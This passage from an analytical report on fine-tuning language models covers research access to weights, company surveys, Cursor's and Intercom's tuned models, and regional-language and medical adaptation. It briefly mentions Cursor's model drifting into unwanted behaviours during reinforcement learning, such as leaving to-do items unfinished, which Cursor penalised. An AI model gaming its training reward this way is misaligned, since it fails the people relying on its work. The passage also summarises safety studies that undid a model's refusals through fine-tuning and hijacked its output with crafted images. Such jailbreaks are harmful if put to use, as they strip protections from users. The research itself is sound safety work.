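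**Examining a model's internals** usually requires the weights. Log-probabilities are enough to measure how well a model predicts a text or how much probability it assigns to an answer. To see how it produced the answer, researchers read the activations, which are far larger. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 layers outputs 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is about 262 GB for a million tokens, while the log-probabilities for the same tokens take about 4 MB. A service could run the researcher's analysis where the model is hosted and return only the results, but Tinker's custom loss functions don't support this.

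The researcher can still train the adapter on the service, then download it and examine the adapted model at home. One consumer graphics card is enough for a model of this size. By saving adapters during training, the researcher could also see how the model changed. According to Thinking Machines' *What's new*, Tinker's free plan stores up to 100 saved versions or 100 GB, and further storage costs $0.10 per GB a month.

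This arrangement fails for the largest models. Researchers can train an adapter for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Tinker, but to read the model's activations they would need to load all 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, the weights take up about 1.4 TB and would fill eighteen 80 GB processors. Most models in the Georgetown study were far smaller, with between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Many academics are allowed to download the strongest open-weight models but don't have the hardware to run them.

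**Compression** mostly means rounding or removing weights, so researchers need access to them. Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to copy a large "teacher", is a partial exception. Miller and colleagues counted it as needing weights when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities or internal features as well as its text. Fireworks AI now hosts two versions that use probabilities. In one, the student generates text, and training compares the log-probabilities that both models assign to each token. In the other, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the few most likely next tokens. Matching the teacher's internal features still requires the weights.

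**Combining and modifying models** both involve working directly on a model's internals. A researcher who blends two models does arithmetic on both sets of weights. FlashAttention, another of the study's examples, changed how the processor calculates attention in GPT-2 to save memory and time. At least seven other papers in the sample used it. On a hosted service, the provider writes the code that calculates attention, and customers can't replace it.

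Hardware benchmarking requires the weights on the device being tested. Any work on a machine with no network connection also requires local weights, whether the machine is offline for secrecy or because the finished system has to run offline.

At least a quarter of the 258 papers involved neither fine-tuning nor continued pretraining, and a training service would have been little help for most of that work. The share that would still require the weights is probably well above a quarter, because many papers that involved training a model also involved compressing, examining or modifying it.

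### Repeating an experiment later

Some research requires neither training a model nor access to its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) matches research aims to the access they require. A closed model is enough to show that at least one language model can do a task, because one recorded success is sufficient evidence. It can also generate candidate solutions that the researcher can check independently, such as proofs.

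A result from a closed model may not hold beyond the day of the test, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment on recognizing prime numbers in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% within three months in 2023. The provider may also add hidden instructions, filters or search tools, so outsiders cannot tell whether the language model or another part of the product caused a result. Once the provider retires the model, nobody can repeat the experiment.

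Hosted training of an open-weight model avoids much of this, since the base model's weights are public and anyone can run them with a published adapter. But services retire these models too. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* recommends that users of the Llama-3.1-8B base model switch to Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and advises customers to avoid "hard dependencies on any specific model". That is reasonable advice for a company maintaining a product, but a researcher can't repeat the same experiment with a different base model.

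Even with the same weights, results can vary with the processor, the software version and the precision of the calculations. According to Tinker's update notes, slight differences in arithmetic between the system that writes the drafts and the one that trains the model can make reinforcement learning unstable. Researchers who run everything themselves can record these details and keep them constant. Michaelov and colleagues also suggest keeping a copy of an open-weight model, because its developer may update it or take it down.

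### Safety researchers who tune models to study them

Some safety researchers fine-tune a model to study how the training changes it. In one of the eight closed-model papers, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2 on their own machines. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of examples designed to undo its safety training made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training it on about 52,000 ordinary instructions also unintentionally weakened its refusals.

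For another of the eight papers, "The Reversal Curse", researchers tuned GPT-3 and an early Llama model on 3,600 examples of invented statements of the form "A is B". Neither model could then reliably work out that B is A.

Both experiments used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so a researcher could now run similar ones on Tinker with an open-weight model. The Stanford project on detecting hidden influences on a model's answers already used Tinker this way. Safety work that relies on a model's internals still needs the weights. The Singapore team, for example, had to find the layers that mattered for safety before they could edit them. In another study, researchers altered images so that a model reading them would write whatever the attacker chose. These attacks use the model's gradients to find the changes that will work.

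Researchers can't answer every question about closed models by studying open ones. Qi and colleagues wanted to know whether a paying customer could weaken the safety training of a model that the public was using. They could test this only through the provider's own tuning service, which changes the weights without releasing them. OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed model they tested, so other researchers can repeat only the Llama half of the experiment. Once OpenAI ends self-service tuning, they won't be able to run such tests on its other closed models either.

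Tests on Gemini or Claude models tuned through Google or Amazon would be harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that both services had safety measures. A test would measure those safeguards along with the model, and an outside researcher would have trouble separating their effects.

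## Companies: what surveys and named cases show

In surveys, the share of companies or developers that tune language models ranges from 17% to 74%. Much of the spread comes from differences in who answered and what counted as tuning. The better figures for the share of companies that use a tuned model in a product run from about 17% to 30%, and they come from people who already build with AI. A few of the companies that tune, including Cursor and Intercom, have heavily used products, so a count of companies may understate how much people use tuned models.

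### Twenty teams that run AI agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or a pilot. According to the abstract, 70% rely on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of tuning weights.

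That 70% is 14 of the 20 interviewed teams. The survey had 47 questions, including some on how people write their prompts and how many models they combine, but none about tuning. The abstract puts the 70% between two percentages from the survey, so a reader could mistake it for a finding about many more systems. If the 20 teams had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%.

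The researchers started with people they knew at large technology companies and widened the search from there, so the sample was not random. Fifteen of the 20 teams worked at late-stage or mature organizations, and most were in the Americas. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Intel, supported the study with gifts, but they sell such different things that they have no obvious common interest in its results.

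Of the six teams that did tune models, five used supervised fine-tuning. Two of those used it consistently, to teach the model about a particular business. The other three used it only for some corporate clients, when the client had training data and the gain justified the cost. The sixth team, in biomedical research, used models trained with reinforcement learning. Tuning rarely replaced prompting altogether. Four of the five teams that used supervised fine-tuning also ran untuned models in the same system.

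Among the teams that didn't tune, two said existing models already did the job. Others said that tuning took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the base model changed. The teams also had little financial reason to switch to a small tuned model, because even an expensive model cost very little to run compared with the doctors' or engineers' time it saved. Cost did matter to one team that had a very large volume of infrastructure maintenance, and it tuned an open-weight model on processors its company already owned.

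Model upgrades cause trouble for prompts too. Some teams found that a newer model broke a system they had built around an older one, and kept both models running. Rewriting a prompt is still much quicker than retraining. Only one of the 20 teams had explored automatic prompt optimizers such as GEPA, and 9% of the survey respondents who answered the question about them used one. The optimizers' strong test results therefore can't explain why most teams chose prompting.

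The study also covers only agents, so a company that prompts its agent but has fine-tuned a small model to sort incoming email would count as not tuning.

### How the question changes the percentage

Larger surveys mostly cover broader questions. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, published *State of Agent Engineering*. The investment firm Amplify Partners surveys AI engineers every year, and *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) gives that year's results. Notion, a software company, ran the 2026 edition with Amplify and Vercel, which hosts websites and AI applications. FutureCIO's *Study finds 74% of ASEAN enterprises train LLM models with enterprise data* describes a report by Economist Impact for Databricks, which sells tools for working with company data.

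| Survey | Respondents | What the share measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, interviews | 20 teams with an agent in production or a pilot | The agent uses a tuned model | 30% |
| LangChain, late 2025 | 1,340 people, 63% of them in technology | The organization fine-tunes models | 43% |
| Yaron, 2025 | Hundreds of engineers who build with AI | They fine-tune the models they use | 41% |
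| Notion, 2026 | 1,053 people, mainly founders and engineers | They use fine-tuning to adapt a model for their product | 26% |
| Notion, 2026 | The same people | They use an open-weight model that their own team tuned | 17% |
| FutureCIO, undated | Companies in Southeast Asia | The company "trains" language models with its own data | 74% |

The wording of the 2026 survey's questions matters a lot, because the same people gave very different answers to related questions. Besides the 17% and the 26%, *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports that 48% had no fine-tuning pipeline, meaning the software and data needed to tune models repeatedly. The other 52% had built or bought one, or were doing so. Some of them may have been preparing to tune a model or may have stopped.

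The 26% also leaves out reinforcement learning, which the survey listed as a separate technique and 22% of respondents chose. Since people could choose both, between 26% and 48% trained a model in some way. Some respondents probably read the terms loosely, since 9% said they used models that their company had trained from scratch, which is far too expensive for most small companies unless the models are tiny.

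Even the share that uses open-weight models differs between two accounts of the same survey. Notion gives 54%, the sum of the 37% who use them as released and the 17% who tune them. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) gives 45%, presumably because it counts people who do both only once. If so, about 9% do both, which is roughly half of those who tune open-weight models.

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of engineers who reported fine-tuning fell from 41% to 26%. The drop is consistent with OpenAI's account of falling demand but doesn't confirm it, because the two figures aren't comparable. In 2025, people who said they fine-tuned could then name reinforcement learning as their method, while in 2026 it was a separate answer. The share using retrieval also fell, from 70% to 49%, which suggests that a change in the questions or the respondents accounts for part of both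 declines. The 2025 edition is one of the few surveys that asked about fine-tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning was the most common, and many respondents mentioned LoRA or QLoRA.

In LangChain's survey, 57% of respondents said their organizations weren't fine-tuning, and the 43% figure is the remainder. That figure doesn't separate experiments from products, and the share of respondents with no agent in production was also about 43%. LangChain suggests that companies avoid fine-tuning because it requires investment in data, labelling and upkeep, but this is its interpretation of the result.

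The Databricks figure of 74% probably measures something other than fine-tuning. FutureCIO contrasts the companies in the 74% with those that use general models "without contextual enterprise data", so a company that adds its documents through retrieval might well have been counted as training a model. Databricks also benefits if executives believe that most of their competitors train models on private data.

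Survey results depend as much on who is asked as on how the questions are worded. Futurum's *AI Workload Priorities Diversify as Enterprises Push Compute Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed people who make decisions about AI infrastructure. Only 35% said their main workload was running models at scale, and the rest were spread over fine-tuning and two other kinds of training. Such people are much more likely than those who pay for a closed model by the token to work at a company that trains models.

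Large companies may fine-tune less than startups. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports on a survey of 100 senior executives at large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in OpenAI. Wang, Kahl and Xu write that these companies have moved away from fine-tuning, towards better prompts and sending different tasks to different models, while startups often deploy tuned open-weight models. They give no percentage for either group. The survey didn't cover startups, so the claim about them must rest on other evidence.

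None of these surveys used a random sample of companies. Nearly all reached people who already work with AI, so the share of all companies that tune a model is probably far below 17%.

### Companies that train their own product models

Cursor, Intercom and Visa have each described a tuned model in some detail. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and its research team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains the training of one model. Intercom sells Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions for other companies, and announced its own model in *Announcing Fin Apex*. Of the three, only Visa's transaction model is known to use LoRA.

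| Company and task | Base model | Training | Weights trained | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, writing code | Kimi K2.5, 1.04 trillion weights | Continued pretraining, then reinforcement learning | All of them | Strong coding at a lower cost than leading closed models |
| Intercom, answering customers | An open-weight model that Intercom hasn't named | Reinforcement learning based on whether problems were solved | Not given in the announcement | More problems solved, lower cost, faster answers and a product that rivals can't easily copy |
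| Visa, finding rare transactions | Llama, 1 billion weights | Supervised training on labelled transactions | A rank-32 adapter | Better detection from private data |

**Cursor** chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 after comparing base models on their knowledge of code, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently they ran. It first continued pretraining the model on a large dataset that was mostly code, which is the kind of training where LoRA does worst. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, fully fine-tuning a model this size would take about 16.6 TB of memory, or more than 200 processors with 80 GB each. Cursor trained at lower precision, which probably reduced the memory needed somewhat.

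To find out whether continued pretraining was worth the expense, the team ran a smaller test on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. It trained three versions on different amounts of code, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards at the end. In the Llama 2 note-writing project, by contrast, continued pretraining at first made the notes worse.

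For reinforcement learning, Cursor built practice environments that closely copied its own product. The reward depended on both the quality of the code and the model's behavior. It penalized unnecessary work, with the penalty rising fastest on short tasks, where users notice a delay most. It also penalized the model for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The team had to keep watching for new behaviors, such as when the model started putting long stretches of reasoning into code comments.

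Cursor found that its model's average score and its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model little that is new and mainly makes it more likely to pick solutions it could already find, and the large gains from training just 13 weights fit that view. If reinforcement learning did nothing else, the average score would rise but the chance of solving a problem at least once would barely change. This is one company's result with one model, but the training run was much longer and broader than those in most academic experiments.

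Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' own coding sessions, and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs. CursorBench tasks are closer to the product's real work, with a median solution that changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. But Cursor designed both the test and the training around its own product, which gives its model an advantage on CursorBench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, a later version with the same base model and training recipe, also did well in outside rankings, placing third on an index of coding agents from the testing company Artificial Analysis and second on cost per task.

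Cursor needed access to train every weight, but it did not need its own machines. In response to reports that Composer 2 was built on its model Kimi K2.5, Moonshot posted a statement, quoted by Willison, that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted platform for reinforcement learning and for running the model.

Depending on another developer's model has since become a more visible risk for Cursor. OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access to its models on November 12, 2026, and later postponed the cutoff without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The plan can't have motivated Composer 2, which came out in March. It also reflects an unusual situation, because SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August. In its announcement of the sale, Cursor (2026) emphasized access to SpaceX's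 processors and described Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two could build together. Tuning another company's model may therefore prove to be a temporary stage for Cursor.

**Intercom** replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Fin Apex 1.0 as the model that writes Fin's answers, and the new model soon handled nearly all of Fin's English-language chats and emails. According to Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*, Fin Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of customers' issues. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tied at 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 69.6%.

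Intercom's announcement features a larger gain, from 68% to 75% at one big customer in the games industry. That customer had been using the older Sonnet 4.0, so switching to a newer closed model might have produced part of that gain. Intercom also chose which customer to feature. The two-point lead over the best closed models is a better estimate of what training added.

A two-point lead matters more to Intercom than to most companies because Fin handles so many conversations. It was resolving almost 2 million issues a week at a 73.1% success rate, which implies about 2.7 million conversations. Raising that rate by two percentage points would resolve about 55,000 more issues a week. Intercom also had good training data because it can see whether each conversation solved the customer's problem. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports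 that the company based its reinforcement learning on those outcomes.

Intercom took on an earlier project to save money. It was paying $250,000 a month to summarize text with a GPT model, and saved almost all of that by tuning a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, according to an episode of the podcast Chain of Thought with Fergal Reid, who leads the company's AI work. At that rate, a project that cost $1 million would pay for itself in a little over four months. The clinic in the earlier break-even example would need decades to spend that much on notes.

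Fin's resolution rate rose from 30% to nearly 70% before Apex, and Reid attributes most of the gain to the systems around the language model, such as the search that finds relevant help pages. Intercom trained one of those systems itself, a small model that ranks search results. A survey that covers only a company's main language model would miss this kind of tuning.

Tunguz, in *Would you choose one software over another*, expects the advantage of specialized models like Apex to shrink as general models improve. Intercom has so far responded by training a new version. Fin reports that Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (false statements the model makes up). Apex 2.0 uses a stronger base model as well as new training data, so some of that gain came from progress in open-weight models. These figures don't show how Apex 2.0 compares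 with the several closed models released since Apex 1.0.

Intercom fine-tunes models and keeps the weights. Its *AI model training and fine-tuning* explains that it trains and runs its custom models on its own AWS infrastructure, after removing personally identifying details from the data. It still buys a lot from Anthropic for other parts of Fin and for its engineers.

**Other companies.** Forrester's *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen* lists Thomson Reuters and Harvey, which have tuned models for legal work, as well as the insurer Travelers and the marketing software company Optimizely. The case for tuning is strongest for companies like these, which have specialist data or expertise that general models may lack. Forrester still calls releases of such models "a relative trickle" across most large companies. Databricks, however, stopped work on its own general model because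 of the cost, and ServiceNow stopped updating its model and now supports other companies' models.

Companies that use open-weight models don't always tune them. In Sacra's *Fireworks AI customer at Hebbia on serving state-of-the-art models with unified APIs*, a former user at Hebbia says the company paid Fireworks AI to run open-weight models but wasn't very interested in fine-tuning, and that Hebbia's customers mainly wanted access to the latest models.

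### Whether a few companies account for most of the use

A survey gives Intercom, which handles millions of conversations a week, the same weight as a startup with ten customers. Figures based on tokens differ greatly from survey results. The Next Web (2026) reports that Fireworks AI processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, 95% of them on specialized models.

Fireworks AI sells tuning, so it attracts companies that want tuned models. The 95% is also a share of tokens, not of customers. In October 2025, Fireworks AI reported processing 10 trillion tokens a day for more than 10,000 customers, or about 1 billion per customer on average. A ten-doctor clinic that writes 50,000 notes a year would use about 340,000 tokens a day. A few customers as large as Cursor could account for most of the 95%, even if thousands of others, like Hebbia, never tuned anything.

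A short calculation shows how a minority of companies could supply a large share of all use. Suppose a fraction $f$ of companies tune models, each of them uses $k$ times as many tokens as the average company that doesn't, and they send a fraction $s$ of their tokens to tuned models. The share of all tokens that go to tuned models is then

$$\frac{f k s}{f k + (1 - f)}$$

If $f$ is 17%, as in the 2026 survey, and these companies send half their tokens to tuned models, those models process 8.5% of all tokens when every company uses the same number. The share rises to 34% if the companies that tune models each use ten times as many tokens as the others. If only 5% of companies tuned models but each used fifty times as many tokens as the others, the share would be 36%.

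Nobody has published good estimates of $k$ or $s$, but differences of that size in total use are plausible. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives data from Vercel's gateway, which passes requests on to many models. Its customers range from teams with a few hundred requests a month to teams with more than 10 million. The largest teams regularly use 35 models on average, so a company can use models heavily and still send only a modest part of its work to one it tuned.

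At the same gateway, the share of open-weight models depends on whether one counts customers, tokens or spending. In June 2026, about one in eight of its large corporate customers ran an open-weight model in production. Across all customers, open-weight models processed 29% of tokens but accounted for less than 4% of spending. Anthropic's models processed 32% of tokens and accounted for 61% of spending, at least 14 times as much per token as open-weight models. These figures don't separate tuned from untuned models, but they suggest that cheap tuned models could do a lot of work and hardly appear in spending data.

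Public data on model use also leave out most tuned models. OpenRouter, a popular gateway that publishes usage rankings, doesn't host fine-tuned models, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. Activant estimates that OpenRouter handles 5% to 10% of the world's AI tokens and that Fireworks AI handles about nine times as many as OpenRouter. Fireworks AI would then handle 45% to 90% of the world's tokens, which is hard to believe given how many people use Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. At least one of the estimates must be wrong, or the companies count tokens differently.

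Companies can also use a tuned model without tuning it themselves. A retailer that buys Fin uses Intercom's tuned model to answer customers, but would truthfully say in a survey that it doesn't fine-tune. Wang, Kahl and Xu found that large companies were buying more finished AI applications instead of building their own. If the makers of those applications tune their models, fewer large companies could tune models themselves while more of their work depends on tuning.

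A small number of software companies therefore probably account for much of the use of tuned models, but no published figures establish this. The best evidence would be figures from each large hosting company showing how many tokens go to tuned models and what share of those tokens comes from its ten largest customers. The figures would need to exclude models that have only been compressed or sped up, and companies such as Intercom that run their own models would have to report separately. A survey could provide partial evidence by asking each company what share of its production requests goes to models whose weights it has changed, and which of the AI products it buys use a tuned model.

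## Public institutions, smaller languages and regulated fields

Governments, hospitals and language communities have three main reasons to adapt open-weight models: general models handle some languages badly, some data is not allowed to leave the premises, and a foreign supplier can withdraw its service. Poor coverage of a language is a reason to change a model's weights, while the other two are reasons to keep one's own copy of them, unless a contract with a hosted service gives enough protection.

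### What a contract can cover

Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, had several open-weight models write 100,000 random passages each and measured the share in each language. English made up a much larger share than it does in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that is about 40% English. Qwen3-32B scored 95.6% on school mathematics problems in English, 77.6% on the same problems in Japanese and 74.4% in Swahili.

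Institutions can close such a gap without owning hardware. AI Singapore, a government-funded program that builds models for Southeast Asia, trained one generation of them on rented Amazon machines and another on Google's cloud.

Confidentiality is harder to settle by contract. Included Health's agreement with OpenAI was enough for its notes, but some hospitals and public offices can't send records outside at all. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* reports tests of six open-weight models on French-language records from a Swiss hospital. The researchers chose open-weight models partly because commercial services process data externally. They only prompted the models, so they had a reason to hold the weights but not to change them.

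| Reason | What a hosted service could offer | When the institution needs the weights on its own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The model handles a language badly | Further training and a download of the result | Only if the model must run on site |
| The data are confidential | A contract on storage and access, perhaps with a data center in the same country | When a law or policy forbids sending the data outside |
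| The supplier is foreign | A domestic company that runs an open-weight model | When no outside company may have the power to switch the service off |

Holding the weights removes only part of the dependence on a foreign supplier. Computer Weekly reports that AI Singapore built one of its models on Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. AI Singapore could keep running that model if Alibaba stopped publishing new ones, but it would need another base model for its next version.

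### How Singapore adapts a model to its region

AI Singapore's models are called SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the training of two of them.

The team used two sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as base models. One has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion per token, and the other has 120 billion and uses 12 billion. Earlier versions started from Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, so the team has repeated the training for each new base.

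A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a model reads and writes. Nemotron's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A training passage of 8,192 tokens therefore holds about a fifth as much Tamil as it would with the earlier tokenizer, and the model needs about five times as many steps to write a Tamil sentence. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer anyway, because replacing it would have meant changing the matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back.

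Swallow, a Japanese university project, made the opposite choice for its first model in 2023. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) explains that the team expanded Llama 2's vocabulary before training. AIST, a Japanese research institute involved in the project, says the team added about 16,000 Japanese tokens. Each new token needs a row in both the input and output matrices, so the expansion adds about 131 million weights to the smallest Llama 2.

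Continued pretraining used 150 billion tokens for the smaller SEA-LION model and 33.5 billion for the larger one. Most of the data was questions and answers, worked reasoning, code and translations rather than ordinary web pages. The reasoning and code were meant to preserve skills Nemotron already had. The amount of text has varied widely between versions. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports about 500 billion tokens for a version 4 model built on Gemma and 100 billion for one built on Qwen.

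**Instruction training.** The team mixed supervised fine-tuning with distillation on the student's own answers. The teacher, a Nemotron model with 550 billion weights, supplies the probabilities of its likeliest choices for each token, and training reduces

$$\sum_t \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}) \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})}{q(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $q$ is the teacher's. The student becomes more like the teacher in exactly the situations that its own answers lead to. Finally, the team merged the weights of each model with those of one of Nvidia's own instruction-following models.

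Training both models took roughly 13,000 processor hours together, which would cost about $40,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, excluding failed runs, data and salaries. Singapore's budget for SEA-LION and one other family of models is S$70 million (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*), so the final training runs are a tiny part of the expense.

The next table gives scores on SEA-HELM, a set of tests that AI Singapore developed with native speakers.

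| Language | 30 billion weights: before | After | 120 billion weights: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| **Average** | **46.9** | **51.6** | **49.3** | **63.4** |

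Burmese and Tamil account for about three fifths of the larger model's gain. Indonesian, which Nemotron already handled well, hardly improved. The smaller model's Thai score fell slightly, although the technical report describes gains in all seven languages. Filipino improved even though the continued pretraining included no Filipino text, perhaps because the instruction data included some.

The larger model gained three times as much as the smaller one from less than a quarter of the text, so the number of tokens alone doesn't predict the result well. The larger model also had a longer instruction stage. Without scores from between the stages, readers can't tell which step mattered most.

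*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports such scores for an earlier version, adapted from Llama-3.1-8B with 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining and 16.8 million instruction examples. The language scores below are averages across Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil, and the conversation scores leave out Tamil.

| Stage | Language tasks | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-following Llama | 40.9 | 56.1 |
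| After continued pretraining and mainly English instructions | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| After instructions mostly in regional languages | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| After merging with earlier stages and other Llama models | 49.8 | 58.2 |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 44.9 | 65.9 |
| After a final merge | 55.4 | 65.4 |

Training on regional languages made the model worse at conversation, and merging, which no closed model would allow, helped to bring that skill back.

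The choice of base model mattered more than the training. Google's unmodified Gemma 2, which is about the same size, scored 58.4 on the language tasks, higher than the Llama model after training. The team also adapted Gemma 2, which raised its score to 62.3.

### Whether LoRA is enough for a new language

Projects with enough hardware usually train every weight, as one would expect from LoRA's weakness on large datasets. Ng and colleagues used full fine-tuning for all their instruction training. AI Singapore continued pretraining its 120-billion-weight model on 32 processors with about 4,500 GB of memory in total, more than twice what full fine-tuning needs by the usual rule of thumb.

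Small teams use LoRA when they lack the hardware for full fine-tuning. *Soro* (2026), a model for Tajik, was trained with LoRA because its developers were short of computing power. They set the rank at 128 for a model with 12 billion weights and 64 for one with 27 billion, because they expected a new language to need larger changes than instruction training does. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, reports that full fine-tuning of generative models above 2.7 billion weights was impossible on a 24 GB processor.

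A small enough base model avoids the problem. *LLiMba* (2026) adapts a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to Sardinian on a single processor. It uses full fine-tuning to teach the language and adapters only for the instruction stage. A community with one processor therefore has to choose between changing all of a small model and part of a larger one.

### What more Japanese text adds

A language project can add knowledge about a country to a strong base model. The Swallow project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) reports continued pretraining of OpenAI's two open-weight models on 400 billion tokens, nearly half of them from Japanese web text. Scores on a test of knowledge about Japan rose by 13.0 points for the smaller model and 11.4 for the larger. The larger model lost 8.6 points on a test of science questions in English, and the team doesn't yet know why.

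Gains were smaller when the base model was Qwen3. According to the Swallow project's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, followed by instruction training, added 3.6 to 4.6 points on the same test. In the 8-billion-weight version, knowledge about Japan came almost entirely from continued pretraining and barely changed afterwards. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improved reasoning, including in science and programming.

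Takase and Honda question whether continued pretraining saves money. Across models of different sizes, each doubling of the computation spent on Japanese text added about the same number of points to scores on Japanese culture, whether developers trained a new model or adapted an existing one. But scores on mathematics and general knowledge depended on total computation, regardless of language. A team that wants a model to know about Japan and also do mathematics therefore still saves money by starting from an existing model, because it doesn't have to pay for the mathematical training.

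Continued pretraining can also make a model worse at some tasks. In one company's Japanese version of Qwen2.5, the score on a Japanese quiz rose from 49.9 to 70.5, but the score on mathematics problems in Japanese fell from 76.0 to 32.8. Takase and Honda's trend is only a rough fit to models from many developers, none with more than 32 billion weights.

### A Swiss hospital and a Swiss canton

LoRA was enough for the discharge notes in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*. The researchers used local machines to generate notes in German from a Swiss hospital's records. They tuned Mixtral 8×7B, an older open-weight model from Mistral, with QLoRA and compared it with prompted versions of Mixtral and two larger models. Physicians rated the notes without knowing which model had written them.

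The tuned model outperformed the others, including the larger ones, on every kind of evaluation. But the physicians often disagreed with one another, and the study used past records, so it doesn't show how the model would perform on a ward. It also compared only open-weight models. In a urology study cited in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, GPT-4 wrote discharge letters from a prompt alone, and reviewers found them more informative than letters by junior doctors. A hospital that is allowed to use an outside service might therefore not need to fine-tune a model.

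The Swiss canton of Ticino has a translation tool based on a fine-tuned model. The canton's staff work in Italian but handle documents in several languages, many of them confidential. They may use the online translator DeepL, but sometimes have to remove names and other private details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes the replacement, which runs in the canton's own data center.

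A local company, Artificialy, built the tool from the 8-billion-weight version of Apertus, which EPFL helped to develop. The company trained it in several stages on increasingly selective translation data, ending with human translations and feedback. On the company's own test, the model's score rose from 90% to 94%, compared with 92% for the untuned 70-billion-weight version.

The canton had to hold the weights to keep its documents confidential, but it could have done that with an untuned Apertus. Tuning let the canton use a model that takes up 16 GB instead of 140 GB and still get better translations. In its account, EPFL doesn't compare the tool with DeepL or a closed language model, or say whether the company used LoRA.

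Apertus also reduces dependence on foreign suppliers more than most open-weight models do. Its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights, so another Swiss team could in principle build a successor. That was one reason the canton preferred it to the Mixtral model in the company's earlier tool.

### Specialised models against general ones

Medical tuning usually improves a recent open-weight model, but the best general models still score higher. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on 30 medical tests and ranked them by how often each beat the others.

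| Medical model | Tests | General base model | Medical model | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, 4 billion weights | Checkable answers | 0.321 | 0.378 | Gemini 3 Pro, 0.663 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion weights | Checkable answers | 0.461 | 0.502 | Gemini 3 Pro, 0.663 |
| Baichuan-M3, 235 billion weights | Checkable answers | 0.603 | 0.598 | Gemini 3 Pro, 0.663 |
| Baichuan-M3, 235 billion weights | Open-ended answers | 0.516 | 0.568 | GPT-5.2, 0.639 |

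A newer general model can also outperform a medical one of similar size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B easily beat the MedGemma models in the same study. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two models by 17% and 20% over their base models, but an untuned Qwen3-8B had the highest average of the models tested.

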